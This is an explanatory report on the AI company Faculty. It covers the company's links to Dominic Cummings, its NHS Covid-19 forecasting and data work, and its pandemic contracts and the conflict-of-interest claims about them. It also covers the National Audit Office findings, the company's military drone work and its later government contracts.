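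Cummings's private company, Dynamic Maps, paid Faculty almost £260,000 in 2018 and 2019, more than twice what Vote Leave had paid. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) reported that both Cummings and Faculty refused to say what the money was for. Faculty's lawyers told the Guardian that the company rejected any suggestion of preferential treatment from Cummings, who had become the prime minister's chief adviser in July 2019.

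Cummings's company paid Faculty, so Faculty was not paying him for favours. But he had been a valuable customer shortly before he entered Downing Street, and outsiders cannot tell whether the work was political without knowing what he bought.

Faculty said it stopped political work in 2019. It must have meant work for campaigns and parties, since it kept working for the government. Ma discussed the decision on the UKTN podcast in February 2024, but UKTN's written summary does not give her reasons and quotes only her remark that the media attention was "distracting" Faculty from its core work. That remark is about how the coverage affected the company, not whether the work had been a good idea, though one quoted word is weak evidence of her view.

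### Forecasting hospital admissions

Early in 2020 NHSX, then the NHS's digital unit, hired Faculty to support its new AI Lab, and soon moved the company to work on the NHS Covid-19 Data Store. The store combined data from across the health service so that officials could see how the virus was spreading and decide where to send resources. Palantir, Microsoft, Google and Amazon also worked on it, according to Understanding Patient Data's *Data in the time of Covid-19* (2020).

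As part of the pandemic response, Faculty built the Early Warning System, which forecast Covid-19 admissions and the beds and equipment that hospitals would need. It produced daily forecasts for the country, each region and each hospital. The forecasts looked up to three weeks ahead, according to techUK's *COVID-19 Early Warning System* (2022), a case study that Faculty presented.

Faculty (2021) describes the method as Bayesian hierarchical modelling, which estimates what is happening in one place partly from data on other places. Suppose a small hospital admits two Covid patients one week and six the next. Admissions have tripled, but with such small numbers this could be chance. If admissions across the region rose by a fifth, the model lowers its estimate of the hospital's increase towards a fifth. Chance has less effect on the rate of change at a hospital with hundreds of admissions,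 so the model relies more on that hospital's own figures.

According to Faculty, the system had more than 1,000 users across the NHS by March 2022, won the company and NHS England a prize for healthcare analytics, and helped to save lives. That it helped to save lives is plausible, since a hospital with three weeks' notice can postpone operations and find staff. But checking this would require comparing the forecasts with actual admissions, and having some idea of what managers would have done without them.

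### Four pandemic contracts

Faculty received at least four government contracts for pandemic work in 2020, worth about £3.9 million in total:

| Buyer | Work | Value | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Health and Social Care, for NHSX | AI Lab, including Covid-19 work | £930,000 | February to August |
| Department of Health and Social Care, for NHSX | Covid-19 Data Store | £2,331,398 | April to September |
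| Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government | Analysis of local reports and social media | £400,000 | April to July |
| Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy | Analytics | £264,000 | Not given |

The housing ministry was the buyer in the £400,000 contract, according to the official notice on Contracts Finder (2020). A Cabinet Office minister confirmed this in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Faculty* (2020). Some accounts name the health department instead, but its two contracts were for different amounts, so these accounts are probably mistaken rather than describing a second £400,000 contract.

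Accounts also differ on whether anyone else could compete for that contract. Paul reports a competitive bidding round in which Faculty was the only bidder. Privacy International's *Faculty wins £400,000 UK government contract to analyse social media data* states that the ministry asked no other firm to bid because the government had waived the usual rules to save time. Faculty has always maintained that it won its government work through open and proper procurement.

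UKAuthority's *Government awards £490m in Covid ICT contracts* reports that the National Audit Office (NAO), which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, classed the last three contracts in the table as direct awards through G-Cloud. G-Cloud is a government catalogue of approved technology suppliers. A department can search it, choose a supplier and buy from that supplier without publishing a tender. This helps explain how a minister could describe "a robust selection process" when no rival had submitted a bid. It also suggests the ministry did not need an emergency waiver, because G-Cloud allows direct purchases outside emergencies too.

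The housing ministry said it made the purchase because it had an "urgent need" for more analysts to inform its response to the virus. That need does not explain why it chose Faculty over other companies in the catalogue.

### What data did Faculty see?

Campaigners mainly worried that the Data Store might let private companies access patients' records and profit from them. The government did not release the contracts until June 2020, hours before the news site openDemocracy and the legal campaign group Foxglove were due to start court proceedings, according to Digital Health's *Cabinet minister owned £90,000 shares in Faculty at time of NHSX contract* (2020). Understanding Patient Data, which generally argues for the careful use of health data, said the delay gave "the impression that there’s something to hide".

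The documents partly supported the campaigners. Faculty's contract originally gave it intellectual property rights that would have let it train its technology on the project and profit from the results. Government lawyers said a later amendment had solved the problem, but the government did not release the amendment's details at the time.

Newspapers reported in 2020 that Faculty had responded to privacy concerns by saying the data was anonymous and that its work on the project gave it no access to health data. This appears to conflict with NHS England's *NHS COVID-19 Data Store*, which lists Faculty's level of access as "Pseudonymised/Aggregate/Anonymous". Pseudonymised records describe individual patients, with codes in place of names. Someone who already knew a patient's age, home area and date of admission might be able to identify their record. Faculty may have meant that it saw nothing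 with a name attached, or that its staff never used all the access they had. The Early Warning System is less of a privacy concern because it used aggregate data, such as a hospital's daily admissions.

The housing ministry's contract raised a different privacy question. In its proposal, *Supporting COVID-19 Response* (2020), Faculty offered to analyse written reports on how local areas were coping and to sort social media posts by topic, so that ministers could follow "public perception and emerging issues of concern". Other contract papers gave utility bills and credit ratings as examples of data Faculty might use, but it is unclear whether it ever did.

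Sorting posts by topic need not involve watching individuals. A rise in complaints about food deliveries in one town, for example, is useful information regardless of who wrote them. But the ministry made the project look worse by hiding the social media work. Privacy International's *UK government hires AI firm Faculty to analyse social media postings* reports that the version of the contract released in June omitted this work, which became public only in August. A spokesperson had said the missing passages concerned sensitive data held by the ministry, a description that does not fit a plan to study social media.

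The ministry also told the House of Lords that it had done no cost-benefit analysis of the contract and did not routinely publish its data protection assessments, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government* (2020). Faculty had proposed a team equivalent to about four full-time staff. Over three months, that is roughly 240 days of work, or about £1,650 per person per day if the ministry spent the full £400,000.

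### The conflict-of-interest claims

Lord Agnew, a minister in the Cabinet Office and the Treasury, owned £90,000 of Faculty shares when the company won the pandemic contracts. He oversaw the Government Digital Service and helped oversee procurement across government. He had declared the shares, and the government said he had no part in awarding Faculty's contracts. The NAO found no evidence that he was involved, and noted that neither of his departments had needed to review the contracts.

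According to the NAO, Agnew gave up his shares on 23 August 2020. The Guardian reported that he had put them in a blind trust, which manages a minister's investments without consulting him, and that he was still entitled to the returns. If so, he no longer controlled the shares but could still gain if Faculty did well. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so he could reasonably guess that the trust still held them.

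The second claim concerned Marc Warner's brother, Ben, a data scientist at Faculty. Ben Warner had worked with Cummings on the Vote Leave campaign, and Cummings later recruited him to Downing Street. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, therefore had a brother and a former client close to the prime minister. Faculty's lawyers said Cummings had not influenced its NHS contract, and there is no public evidence that Ben Warner influenced any of the company's contracts. But an adviser can help a company without signing anything, for instance by mentioning its name to an official who needs help quickly, and contract records would not usually show that.

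Marc Warner attended a meeting of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised the government on the pandemic. Critics objected that a private company might influence policy. Warner replied that he went at the request of his client, the NHS, and would attend any meeting it found useful. His answer is reasonable because scientists discussing a forecast may need to question the people who made it. The harder problem is that a supplier that helps shape policy may also create demand for its own services, and the public can judge that risk only if it knows who attends such meetings.

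The fourth claim predates the pandemic contracts. A Faculty executive sat on the board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, when the centre decided to hire Faculty. Faculty said he had withdrawn from the decision. Withdrawing is the standard way to handle a conflict of interest, but the other board members still had to judge a colleague's firm.

### What the National Audit Office found

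The National Audit Office published its findings in November 2020, after examining 20 pandemic contracts in detail, including three of Faculty's. Its press notice, *Government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic*, states that for two of the three Faculty contracts, the department kept no record of considering conflicts of interest.

The exception was the £2.33 million contract for NHSX. LBC's *Deals examined by National Audit Office as part of coronavirus contracts probe* (2020) reports that officials had considered potential conflicts and identified none. That conclusion needed some explanation, because a minister was among the shareholders. Officials had not recorded why they chose Faculty, although G-Cloud's rules required them to, and they published the contract five months after it began, when the guideline was 90 days.

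The departments were responsible for these failures because it was their job to keep the records. The NAO found similar gaps in contracts with other companies, including Deloitte and the research agency Public First. Julia Lopez, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government had needed to buy vital supplies with extreme urgency and made "no apology for that".

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) contains the finding most helpful to Faculty. The auditors found that ministers with potential conflicts had properly declared their interests, and found no evidence that these ministers had taken part in procurement decisions or managed the contracts. But the finding does not cover Cummings and Ben Warner, who were advisers, not ministers. The lack of evidence is also less reassuring because records were poor.

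The investigation covered the period up to 31 July 2020 and did not assess whether the contracts were good value. The NAO chose contracts that already looked risky, so its sample cannot show how common such problems were across government. The three Faculty contracts did not include the £930,000 AI Lab contract or the company's work before the pandemic.

### Drones and other defence work

In January 2025 the Guardian reported that Faculty, which was testing AI models for the government's safety institute, was also developing AI for military drones. The main evidence had been public since November 2023, when Hadean (2023), a British company that builds military simulations, announced a partnership with Faculty and mentioned Faculty's experience of "developing and deploying AI models onto UAVs", or unmanned aircraft.

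The companies planned to train and test AI models in simulated environments, which can supply examples when real data is scarce. The uses Hadean listed were identifying subjects, tracking moving objects and exploring "autonomous swarming", in which many drones coordinate with little or no human direction. Andrew Van Der Lem, Faculty's head of defence, said AI would help Britain "operate quicker and more intelligently than our adversaries".

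None of this shows that Faculty was building weapons. A drone's ability to recognise and follow a person could help rescuers find a lost walker or help a weapon find its target. According to the Guardian, Faculty's work with Hadean did not include weapons targeting. Faculty would not tell the newspaper whether it was working on drones that could use lethal force, citing confidentiality agreements. It said it had strict ethical policies and followed the Ministry of Defence's guidelines on AI.

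Digital Watch's *Faculty AI develops AI for military drones* describes combining safety testing with military work as a source of ethical debate. The two can be compatible, since armed forces that use AI have good reason to want it to be reliable. But autonomous weapons are one of the dangers people fear from advanced AI, and the public could not tell from Faculty's answer how close its work came to such weapons. Ma does not appear to have commented.

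Faculty has since taken on more defence work, with the British arm of the manufacturer Leonardo. Their first projects involve sensors that can point themselves without a remote human operator, according to BusinessCloud. The companies will also study how AI could improve the decoys and jamming equipment that help protect combat aircraft. Marc Warner said the partnership would support national security while ensuring that AI "is deployed safely and ethically". He did not say how much control people would keep over the sensors, although a human-first policy would have to specify this.

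The Guardian had a financial connection to Faculty while investigating it. The newspaper's owner, the Scott Trust, is the sole investor in GMG Ventures, which put about £1.3 million into Faculty in 2019, according to Armitage (2020), in *The Guardian's investment arm profits from controversial Dominic Cummings-linked data firm*. That would have bought less than 2% of the company, then valued at £80 million. The Guardian said its journalism was independent of commercial interests, and it disclosed the stake at the end of its critical articles. The investment is no reason to discount those articles, because the owner stood to gain from Faculty's success.

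### Government contracts since the pandemic

In July 2020 the Guardian counted at least 13 central government contracts awarded to Faculty since early 2018, worth about £3 million. The count probably missed the largest, which the health department did not publish until September. By January 2025 the total had reached at least £26.6 million, according to Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI*. That figure comes from official disclosures, so it may leave out confidential defence work.

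In 2022 the culture department hired Faculty for £1.3 million to help it understand and counter disinformation (Contracts Finder, 2022). A £2.8 million biosurveillance contract followed in 2023. Another contract, worth £2 million, was for testing a platform that lets hospitals use AI to read medical scans. The largest recent award on Contracts Finder (2026), worth more than all four pandemic contracts together, is £4.5 million from the housing ministry for six months' work on AI pilots from January 2026.

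Faculty's public-sector work grew after Cummings left Downing Street in November 2020 and Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in 2024. This is fairly good evidence that departments value what Faculty does, since work that depended on its Vote Leave contacts should have shrunk once they lost power. Those contacts may still have helped Faculty win its early contracts, which it could then have cited when bidding for later ones.
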